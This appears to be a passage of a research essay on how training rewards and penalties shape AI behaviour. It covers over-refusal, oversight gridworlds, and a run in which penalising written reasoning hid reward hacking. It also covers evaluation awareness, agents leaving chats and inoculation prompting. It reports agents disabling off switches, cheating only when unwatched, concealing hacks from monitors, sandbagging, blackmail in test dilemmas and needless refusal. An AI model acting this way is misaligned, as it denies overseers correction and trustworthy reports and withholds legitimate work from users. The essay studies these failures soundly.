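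The model answered 443 more harmless requests but also 64 more harmful ones, a ratio of about seven to one. That may be a good tradeoff for political questions, since wrongly refusing them can keep people from legitimate civic information, but a developer could decide differently if the harmful requests concerned weapons.

Other kinds of harmless examples helped with different mistakes. General helpful answers reduced over-refusal on XSTest more when the model had written them itself. In a matched comparison, over-refusal was 15.2% with answers from another source and 5.2% with the model's own, though unsafe answers were slightly more common with the model's own. Harmless prompts that sounded dangerous also reduced refusals on XSTest, as one would expect from Xue and colleagues' results with refusal triggers.

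The boundary pairs cover only one topic and mainly one model. The same classifier, WildGuard, checked the refusals used in training and counted the refusals in the test. If WildGuard systematically misjudges what counts as a refusal, the model may have learned its mistakes and still scored well.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

With boundary pairs, the model still has to decide whether to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes *safe-completions*, a training method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that instead rewards the most helpful answer within the company's safety policy.

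OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to refuse according to the user's apparent intention. Given two requests for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, it answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. The danger was in the details of the answer, which were the same for both requests.

In reinforcement learning, safe-completions give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

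r = h × s

To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a user asks about a security flaw in a database. A detailed guide to exploiting it might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how to detect and repair the flaw could score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. The bare refusal still earns more than the dangerous instructions, but it is no longer the safe response with the highest reward. A refusal can also earn a high reward if it gives a reason and offers useful alternatives.

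Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and graded their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completions model was safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses, its helpfulness was a little higher for harmless and dual-use requests, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

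Human reviewers largely agreed. On prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. On 620 prompts that involved biological risks or were harmless but appeared to involve them, the two models were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

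These results are better evidence for safe-completions in general than for their use as a fix for over-refusal. The gain was largest on malicious requests, where refusing is usually not a mistake, and small on harmless ones. Safe-completions also changed the example answers that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

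Judging answers also requires recognizing harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) checked a commercial safety judge called Jev against human labels. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Missing harmful answers leaves them unpenalized, but it shouldn't push a model toward over-refusal. A judge that often flagged harmless answers would push it that way, because it would penalize the model for answering requests it should have answered.

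## Do penalties make agents avoid monitored or high-stakes situations, or only behave differently in them?

When a judge misses some harmful answers, a model may learn which ones the judge catches. Suppose a reviewer checks half of a coding agent's jobs and penalizes the agent for deleting databases. The agent might learn to stop deleting databases only in the jobs that are reviewed, which is discrimination. If it can choose its jobs, it might instead learn to pick those that nobody reviews, which is avoidance.

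### Interruptions and absent supervisors

Researchers have studied both possibilities in small simulated worlds, where they control every reward and can tell what caused an agent's behavior. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong considered a supervisor who sometimes overrides an agent's actions. An interruption can reduce the agent's reward even if it isn't a penalty, so the agent may learn to prevent it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns through Q-learning, but do affect what it learns through Sarsa unless researchers modify the algorithm.

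*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a game. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must pass through a cell that interrupts it half the time. An interrupted agent stays there, still losing a point per step, until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can also detour to a button that switches the interruptions off.

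Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour adds four. An agent that ignores the button earns 40 points if it gets through and loses 100 if it doesn't, so it loses 30 on average. An agent that presses the button always earns 36.

Leike and colleagues trained two programs on this game. A2C, a policy gradient method that also learns values, came to press the button. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did not press it, which is what Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But this result depended on Rainbow recording the move that actually took place when an interruption replaced the agent's attempt to move left. Leike and colleagues changed their code to make sure that it did.

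Another game tests whether an agent behaves differently when a supervisor is absent. A shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only if the supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both programs learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

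The penalty clearly caused this discrimination, because the reward function rewards exactly that behavior. The agents couldn't avoid the supervisor, whose presence was decided by chance, but they could use its presence as a cue, and the result depends on that cue. If the supervisor were hidden, the average penalty for stepping on the tile would be 15 points, and an agent would never take a shortcut that saved only five steps. If a hidden supervisor were present just one time in ten, the average penalty would be 3 points and the same shortcut would be worth taking.

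### Choosing between an overseen task and an unoverseen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, let agents choose whether to face oversight. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses whether to do a task for real or in a simulation. Both versions have a loophole worth 1 point more than completing the task properly.

| Task | Complete it | Exploit the loophole | Abort |
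|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no oversight | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real, overseen | 2 | 3 | −3 |

If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy on the simulated one. If the agent exploits the loophole there, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, and it loses 3 points. The supervisor doesn't check an agent that chooses the simulation. The game swaps the agent's choice 10% of the time to ensure that it tries both tasks.

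Langlois and Everitt trained agents with four methods. Two were versions of Sarsa, called "virtual" and "empirical". Another, an *evolution strategy*, tries many slightly different policies and shifts toward those that earn the most total reward. They trained each method 100 times, for 10 million steps each time, and each method reached the same policy in all of its runs. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the game and are not discounted.

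| Method | Choice | In the simulated task | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose the real task and always completed its work would have earned 1.8. Empirical Sarsa avoided the overseen task. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation, where the supervisor looked, and to cheat in the real task. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored the oversight, although they lost points to it in nearly every episode.

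The methods differ in how they value the real task when the agent chooses between it and the simulated one. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action. In the real task, that action is exploiting the loophole, which the agent learns is worth 3 points when the supervisor lets it through. When the supervisor steps in, the program records an abort instead of the attempted exploit, so the value of aborting falls to −3 and the value of exploiting stays at 3. Q-learning therefore keeps valuing the real task at 3 and the simulated one at 1, however often the supervisor stops the agent.

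Sarsa's update uses the value of the agent's next action, and whether the agent avoids oversight depends on which action counts as the next one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would pick, which is to exploit, so it also values the real task at 3. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes place, which is to abort, so it values the real task at −3, lower than the simulated task.

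The size of the penalty hardly matters here. Even with no penalty for aborting, empirical Sarsa would assign the real task a value of 0 and still choose the simulation.

Empirical Sarsa also never learned that the supervisor kept stopping it because it exploited the loophole in the simulation. It lowered the value of aborting and of choosing the real task, but not the value of using the loophole. Its problem resembles that of the people in the planet game who knew which ship attacked them but not which of their clicks had brought it. An agent that understood the check would have had no reason to avoid the real task.

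Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives to get around oversight. An agent has an *adversarial state incentive* if it gains by steering toward situations with less oversight, such as by hiding or disabling an off switch. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it gains by changing its policy so that the oversight doesn't trigger, such as by looking cooperative when a supervisor simulates it. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive. Methods that simply maximize total reward, such as the evolution strategy, have both incentives, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

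Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behavior here arguably preferable, because an agent that keeps getting stopped shows its overseers where the loophole is. But the same indifference to changes in its actions is harmful elsewhere. In another game by Leike and colleagues, an agent on its way to a gold coin can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Langlois and Everitt trained their four methods on simplified versions of this game and the off-switch game. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, because they ignore changes to their actions whether a supervisor or their own impairment causes them. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

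Developers don't train language models with any of these four methods. A2C, which pressed the button, is the closest to the methods they do use, since it is a policy gradient method. As in the room example, a language-model agent trained with such a method could learn to avoid overseen jobs as well as to stop cheating in them, but only if it chose its jobs during training.

### Does a penalty teach a learner not to get caught?

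Some people who work on AI safety expect much more capable systems to end up with something like the evolution strategy's solution. They point out that a trainer can penalize only the misbehavior it detects. An agent that deletes a database only when nobody will notice avoids the penalty, as does an agent that never deletes one, but the first agent also collects whatever reward the unnoticed deletions bring. They conclude that, over a long training run, rewards and penalties will favor agents that avoid getting caught over agents that don't misbehave.

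Some arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose misbehavior gains g points if nobody detects it and loses L points if somebody does, and the chance of detection is d. On average it brings in

(1 − d) × g − d × L

This is positive only if d is below g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 10, that is about 9%. So catching only one case in five would make misbehavior lose on average, as long as the agent couldn't tell which cases the trainer would catch.

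The result changes if the agent can tell which jobs are closely monitored. Suppose half of its jobs carry a visible sign of close monitoring, and the trainer catches 90% of deletions in those jobs but only 1% in the rest. Deleting then loses 8.9 points on average in the closely monitored jobs and gains 0.89 in the others. The trainer catches almost half of all deletions, far more than the 9% that would be enough to discourage deleting if the agent couldn't tell the jobs apart, yet still teaches the agent to delete when the sign is missing. For this to happen, detection must be imperfect, the agent must have a cue that predicts it, and the agent must misbehave often enough without the cue to learn that doing so gains points.

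Defenders of the argument have answers to several objections:

- A trainer could set traps, in which the agent seems to have a chance to misbehave unseen, and penalize it for taking the chance. They answer that this mostly improves the agent's ability to recognize traps. A burglar who sets off an alarm learns something about alarms, but may be as keen on burglary as before.
- "Follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody is looking", and learners may favor simpler rules. They answer that a learner will pick up an exception if the exception pays. Dinsmoor's rats, which pressed less for food only while a signal of punishment was on, are a modest example.
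- A trainer could use a model that has learned from human labels to detect misbehavior. They answer that an agent able to fool the people who wrote the labels could fool the model too.
- Chatbots trained on human feedback show no sign of plotting in this way. They answer that this kind of training adds little to a chatbot's abilities and keeps the model close to its starting behavior.

The answer about chatbots also narrows the argument to future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. The argument may or may not apply to the language models of 2026, which learn a great deal from predicting text but are also trained with more and more reinforcement learning.

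A further objection seems stronger. Detection could improve along with the agent, for instance if other AI systems help with the monitoring. Defenders reply that the monitors would still miss something, but the arithmetic suggests that penalties can still work when they do. The monitors have to be good enough that the agent can't find a reliable cue for what they miss, which is hard but much easier than catching everything.

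The other objection is that training rewards cover only a limited stretch of an agent's behavior, so a scheme whose benefits come much later goes unrewarded. Defenders mainly reject deliberately short-sighted training because they expect it to make AI systems less capable, but that is no reason to doubt that it would make them safer. They also point out that a learner may come to pursue long-term aims anyway, as people do when they plan decades ahead. Critics have replied, it seems rightly, that this shows only that such scheming might happen, not that it is the expected result.

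The conclusion is also hard to test because it concerns what a system would do if it were confident that nobody would find out what it did, and a researcher running an experiment can generally see this.

If the argument is correct, penalties should make agents behave differently in monitored situations much more than they make agents avoid them. An agent that can tell when it is being watched can behave well then, and has no reason to turn down monitored jobs unless unmonitored ones bring more reward. Avoidance is more likely from a learner such as empirical Sarsa, which learns where it is penalized but not what for.

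### A penalty that reached written reasoning

The best evidence of this kind from language models comes from an accident at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior, including *reward hacking*, or getting a high score through a shortcut the trainer didn't intend. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning as well. They give it as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

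Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model's training. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

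If the 26% increase applies to all hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because Google measured hacks and mentions differently, but it suggests that much of the 61% drop came from the model using fewer telltale words when it did mention a hack.

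In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning reduced the mentions, though it comes from a single comparison. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, since a model may discover more shortcuts by training for longer.

The penalty applied directly to the reasoning, so it didn't have to spread there from the answer. A penalty on the final answer alone might also affect the reasoning if the training method penalized every token equally. The steady rate of mentions in the comparison run is some evidence against such spread, assuming Google still penalized shortcuts in the answers in that run.

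The model also didn't avoid the tasks in which it had been penalized. It kept the behavior that the trainer wanted to stop and dropped some of the words that revealed it, much as the evolution strategy changed only the things its supervisor looked at. However, Google didn't compare the model's behavior with and without a sign of monitoring, so the run doesn't show that the model used such a sign as a cue.

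### Good behavior in one context only

Training can also improve behavior in one context and leave it bad in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks in which it learned to hack its rewards. The model then started misbehaving in other ways too. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes actions.

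This looks like the behavior of the rats that stopped pressing a lever only in the box where researchers had punished them. But Anthropic compared two kinds of test, not safety training with and without penalties. Safety training also rewards good answers, and it may have had little effect on situations so different from a chat. The study is not evidence that the model had learned to hide bad behavior to avoid a penalty, but it does show that behavior can depend on context after safety training, which matters to anyone who tests a model only in chats.

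Models can also misbehave more in tests than in ordinary use. The evaluation organization METR couldn't give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its programming tasks because the model cheated so much. Yet some programmers who use it daily have hardly ever seen it cheat, though others find that recent models cheat fairly regularly.

If the difference is real, reward is the most likely explanation, and it could explain the difference without any effect from penalties. In training on automatically graded tasks, a model is rewarded for passing the check, however it does so, and it may have learned to cheat when a task looks graded. When a user asks how to organize a program, cheating would be pointless because there is no answer key to look for.

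*Evaluation awareness*, when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested, would make it easier for the model to tell monitored situations from unmonitored ones and behave differently in them. In their written reasoning, recent models sometimes refer to graders or monitors that the task never mentioned. In one published case, a model taking a capability test reasoned that it shouldn't cheat because something might be monitoring its actions. This roughly fits the argument about getting caught, since the model's stated reason was the chance of detection, not that cheating was wrong.

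A single case doesn't show how common such reasoning is or where it came from. The same research found that reasoning about oversight accompanied both good and bad behavior, and that the text often didn't show why the model had acted as it did. Descriptions of AI testing in its training text could teach a model to recognize tests. Rewards would also encourage it to work out what a grader wants, and penalties would encourage it to work out what a grader will catch. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of a model that differed only in their penalties and compare how often each suspected a test.

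Developers look for the consequences of evaluation awareness. For example, Google discusses it together with deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that recognized such a test could do badly on purpose, and a developer who mistook the low score for a lack of ability might release the model with too few safeguards.

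### Models that can leave a conversation

A model that behaves differently under monitoring is still doing the task, so to test for avoidance, researchers have to give the model a way to leave and see when it does. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) let models leave conversations in one of three ways: by calling a tool that ended the conversation, by writing a particular phrase, or by answering a question, inserted after each message, about whether they wanted to continue.

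Ensign and colleagues first had three open models continue real conversations between people and chatbots. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the way of leaving. These rates are probably too high, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model, which could raise the rate up to fourfold, and because about 22% of the departures recorded with the inserted question were false alarms. After correcting for both problems, they estimated rates of 0.06% to 7%.

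Ensign and colleagues examined all 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had left in one collection. Many involved harmful requests or abusive users, as expected, but others involved role-play, something disgusting, or a user who insisted on being the assistant. The researchers suggest that models may leave harmless role-play because people often use role-play in *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If so, leaving harmless role-play would be an example of sideways spread.

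Qwen also left some conversations after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. Before leaving, it acknowledged the error and said it doubted it could give accurate information. A model that had been heavily penalized for wrong answers might well behave like this, because a correction suggests that more wrong answers are likely. But a model could also have learned the habit from text in which people excuse themselves after an embarrassing mistake, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

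Ensign and colleagues then wrote ten test prompts for each of 163 kinds of situation and tried them on many more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Rates varied a lot with the wording of the instructions and the way a model could leave, so small differences between companies mean little.

Leaving and refusing were partly separate behaviors. In the real conversations, models left without refusing in up to 13% of cases. Across many models, the refusal rate on the test prompts didn't predict how often a model left. Jailbreaks generally made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. These models left without refusing in at most 2% of cases with no jailbreak, and in up to 34% with one.

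A similar thing happened with versions of Qwen3-8B that had been edited internally to remove their tendency to refuse. With some ways of leaving, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%. With the inserted question, however, two of the three edited models left less often than before. Some of these figures are also approximate, because a model that leaves at once never gives an answer that could count as a refusal. The researchers therefore measured refusing and leaving separately and multiplied the rates.

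These results suggest that counting refusals alone can mismeasure avoidance, because a model has several ways to leave and removing one can increase its use of another. But Ensign and colleagues compared finished models, prompts and ways of leaving. They didn't train copies of a model with different penalties, so their results can't establish what caused a high rate of leaving.

A system may also leave a conversation because its developer designed it to. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could end conversations, and users complained that it did so too often. According to Ensign and colleagues, a separate classifier could end a conversation, and the chatbot's instructions told it to stop when a user became confrontational. The model learned neither of these from a penalty.

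### Caution when the stakes are high

Penalties for serious accidents might also teach agents that spend money or handle passwords to refuse, stop early or ask for permission whenever a task looks important, even if it is safe. Programmers sometimes complain that a coding agent won't go ahead because its instructions are technically ambiguous, even though their meaning is obvious. Systematic evidence of needless caution is harder to find, because most tests measure whether agents do too much.

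*ScamWorld* (2026) describes how web agents behave on fraudulent sites. After voicing a concern, agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 episodes involving a payment (23%), but in only 3 of 360 involving passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet (under 1%). When the user's instructions included a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

The agents were far more careful with secrets than with money. Heavier training penalties for leaking secrets could explain this, but so could stricter instructions from developers or more warnings in the training text about giving away passwords. Stopping was the right decision on these sites, so to find out whether the agents are also cautious where they shouldn't be, researchers would need matching tasks on honest sites, where a user who supplies a password usually wants the agent to log in.

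Agents cited the same instruction to explain either decision. Of 354 deceived agents that had expressed concern, 317 gave the user's request as their reason for going ahead. Of 1,700 agents that detected the fraud, 1,230 said the request did not authorize the site's terms. *ScamWorld* notes that these are the agents' own accounts and may not be the real causes.

Measuring needless caution requires a standard for how much caution is right. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) sets one for shopping agents by asking what people would authorize an agent to buy. An agent is overreaching if it commits to more than people would allow, and overcautious if it holds back where they would let it proceed. People wanted more caution when evidence about a product was weak and the seller was pressing them to hurry, so holding back under those conditions is not a fault.

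The experiment also varied the agents' standing instructions over five levels, from cautious to permissive. At the cautious levels, every model held back almost everywhere when it had too little evidence to buy. At the permissive end, the average rate of holding back fell to about 60% for both clothes and hotels. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models still held back nearly everywhere, while the smaller "mini" models almost never did. An agent's caution therefore depends heavily on both the model and its instructions. A developer whose agent asks for permission too often may want to check the instructions before blaming its training.

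*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) comes closest to varying the stakes and the threat of a penalty together. Agents bought supplies for a company under purchasing rules with different levels of enforcement. Low-stakes purchases were routine items such as toner and cleaning supplies, and high-stakes purchases were safety equipment such as fire extinguishers and hard hats. Raising the stakes made little difference to how often the agents followed the rules. Compliance rose in some cases and stayed the same or fell slightly in others. The level of enforcement and the way the rules were presented mattered more.

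This counts somewhat against the idea that important tasks in themselves make agents draw back, but the stakes are much lower with a hard hat than with a production database. The researchers accept that catastrophic stakes might have a different effect. The experiment also measured whether agents followed the rules, not whether they turned the work down. The enforcement seems to have been part of the situation presented to models that had already been trained, so the experiment can show that agents respond to a threatened penalty, but not what penalties in training taught them.

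Neither these three studies nor the one by Ensign and colleagues varied a penalty in training, so none of them can show that penalties make language models leave, stop early or ask for permission needlessly. A direct test would penalize several copies of one agent by different amounts for the same kind of accident, then offer all of them safe jobs with high stakes, including some they could turn down. Che and colleagues' experiment on abstention removed the reward signal from hard questions and left everything else the same, which shows that such a comparison is feasible, at least for small models.

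## How can training penalize an outcome without discouraging what led to it?

Some remedies address specific problems. Matched examples and safe-completions reduce over-refusal, models can report their confidence instead of abstaining without penalty, and animals give up a punished act more easily when they can get the same reward another way. Other remedies apply more widely, and the most direct is to target the penalty more precisely.

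### Penalizing the step at fault

A failed attempt often contains a good deal of correct work. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers from a model in training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through. They also tested the model on 30 competition math problems. On eight of these, it failed all 32 attempts, but solved the problem at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed answer. This test was generous, since it allowed up to 1,024 new attempts per problem.

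Their method uses a second model to find the first error in a wrong answer. The steps before the error receive a partial reward, α, and the error and all later steps receive nothing. Suppose the coding agent makes two attempts at a job, each with four steps of equal length. One succeeds and scores 1. In the other, the agent reads the request and opens the configuration file, both correct steps, but then connects to the live database and deletes it, scoring 0. If every step is given its attempt's final score, subtracting the average of 0.5 gives every step of the failed attempt an advantage of −0.5.

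If α is 0.5, the failed attempt averages 0.25 per step and the two attempts together average 0.625. The sound steps then get −0.125 and the bad ones −0.625. Because sound steps can still be slightly negative, the researchers raise these values to 0 for more capable models. They report better results on several mathematics tests than with final scores alone or with earlier ways of scoring steps.

In the room example, this method would not penalize entering, even for a learner that is usually careless inside, because entering is not an error. But refusing could still be reinforced if it scores above the group's average.

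Finding the faulty step is harder in an agent's work than in a mathematical argument. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the step where an agent carries out a harmful act is usually not the step where it decided to. On one benchmark, the best model judges identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents diagnose their own attempts. The agent lists each mistake with its type, the step where it happened and an exact quotation from that step. A program checks the quotation. The trainer uses recent successes and failures to estimate how strongly each type of mistake is associated with failing, then divides a limited penalty among the faulty steps.

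Two details of the method are meant to prevent new ways of avoiding the penalty. Reinforcement learning does not directly train the diagnoses, so it doesn't directly reward the agent for reporting fewer mistakes. The method also counts mistakes per step rather than in total, because otherwise an agent could reduce its penalty by making shorter attempts.

In a test of the new method, FAULT, a separate model marked the decisive mistake in failed attempts at simulated household tasks. A method would score 1 if it always gave that step the largest penalty, and 0.5 if it always ranked the step second. FAULT scored 0.494, compared with 0.303 for GiGPO and 0.266 for random ranking, but it still often gave the largest penalty to the wrong step. Agents trained with FAULT completed about 91% of new household tasks, compared with 81% for agents trained with GiGPO from the same starting model. They did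 slightly worse than the GiGPO agents on shorter question-answering tasks, so penalizing the right step may matter more in long attempts.

These experiments measured success rather than avoidance, so they don't show whether an agent trained this way is more willing to take harmless steps that once preceded a failure.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

An act can come before an accident without contributing to it. Counterfactual credit therefore asks whether the outcome would have been as likely if the learner had done something else. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), measure an act's contribution as

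w = P(outcome, given the act) / P(outcome) − 1

Suppose the coding agent opens the configuration file in half of its attempts, and deletes a database in 20% of attempts whether or not it opens the file. Then w for opening the file is 0.2/0.2 − 1 = 0, so the penalty doesn't count against opening it. Suppose the agent also logs in as an administrator in half of its attempts, and deletes a database in 40% of those and in none of the others. Then w for logging in is 0.4/0.2 − 1 = 1, so the penalty counts fully against logging in.

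A program can learn the same number from completed attempts. Every attempt that ended in a deletion included the administrator login, as did half of all attempts, which gives 1/0.5 − 1 = 1.

Meulemans and colleagues tested this in a game where an agent can pick up a key at the start, then collects apples of varying value, and can use the key at the end to open a door to a treasure. As the distance between the key and the door grew, the other methods got worse at learning to take the key, but their method stayed fairly stable.

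They also found that the question has to be about the reward, not the exact situation in which it arrived. If every action leaves a trace in the situation, every action seems to have been necessary for reaching it. This would be a serious problem for a language model, because its context normally includes everything it has written so far.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the 2023 method work better when random rewards follow each action. The 2023 version credited immediate rewards in the ordinary way, which added a lot of noise, so the new version applies the counterfactual weights to those rewards too. In a 50-step game where only the first decision matters (whether to take an umbrella), it learned faster than the original and standard methods. In a game of catching fruit, it did best when the agent had to commit early and the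 random rewards were large. When the random rewards were small, a standard policy gradient method with a learned value function usually did better. That standard method also did far better at landing a simulated spacecraft, where useful feedback comes quickly.

With language-model agents, researchers can directly test which steps caused a failure. Shah changes one step of a recorded attempt and runs the agent forward from there to see how the chance of failure changes. In a test case where two steps together caused a failure, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and a third step almost none. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method, which counts a step as responsible if at least one proposed replacement turns the failure into a success. Both methods require an environment where the attempt can be repeated safely, which rules out a live database.

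Like a perfect value function, counterfactual credit still discourages acts that actually lead to penalties. If the learner in the room example enters half the time and is careless on 20% of its visits, w for entering is 0.2/0.1 − 1 = 1.

### Teaching the reasons

A score of −1 for deleting a database doesn't specify which lesson the coding agent should learn. Teaching the agent why the deletion was wrong might help it learn the right one.

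Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their targeted test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned the model on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on the targeted test |
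|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers got the examples with more reasoning by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The advice examples looked quite unlike the test because the user faced the dilemma instead of the model.

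Training on advice and training on temptations like those in the targeted test worked about equally well on that test. In separate automated audits covering many other situations, training on temptations did not reduce misbehavior, and the model trained on advice did best overall.

It isn't certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways. Most of these experiments used imitation, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects with the same prompts in reinforcement learning. The scores measure only misbehavior, so they don't show whether a model that has learned the reasons is less likely to refuse harmless requests.

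*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues against training on narrow rules, using the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a user brings up an emotional topic. If training enforced this rule even where it didn't serve the user, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. It could then act self-protectively in situations unrelated to emotions. The effect would spread sideways through the model's picture of its own character, so the situations would not need to look alike. A coding agent penalized for every risky command, including ones the user had good reason to want, might similarly learn to put avoiding blame ahead of getting the work done.

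The constitution therefore generally favors judgment over rules but keeps some firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious. The argument is plausible, but the example is an illustration, not an experimental result.

The effects of training can also generalize too narrowly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a useful check on the May results because it also comes from Anthropic.

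*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. AI agents devised training methods to mitigate ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But these failures already had public benchmarks, which gave the agents a clear target.

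### Telling the model that the unwanted act is allowed

Sometimes a trainer can't catch a bad act. Suppose a flaw in some of the coding agent's exercises lets a program pass by quitting before the tests run. Training will reward the agent for using this trick. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may start to misbehave in other ways.

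*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent that wider change. During training, the trainer adds an instruction that asks for the trick or permits it, then later removes the instruction. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which stated that reward hacking "is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." Using the trick then counts as doing what was asked, so the reward doesn't favor a general willingness to cheat. The instruction also makes the model likely to use the trick from the start, so training changes less about how the model behaves without the instruction.

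Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the technique reduced unwanted behavior in four settings without much loss of the abilities they wanted to teach. Prompts that drew out the behavior more strongly before training also reduced it more afterward, as the explanation predicts. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning with a single system prompt.

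In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time when the prompt included the training instruction and hardly ever without it. In animal-learning terms, they had learned a discrimination, with the instruction as the cue. The tendency to cheat remained, and anyone can trigger it by including the instruction in the prompt.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) measured this with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to write expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. It compared an ordinary English instruction with a new token that users can't type.

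| Instruction during training | Cheating when not asked to | Cheating when asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| English | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| New token | 4.4% | 29.7% |

Before training, the model cheated 31.5% of the time when asked, so the new token left users with about as much influence as they had before. But Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the habit rather than deleting it. With access to the models' weights, they found unusual prompts that restored much of a bad habit in two of the three models they attacked. The method also failed for sycophancy and harassment.

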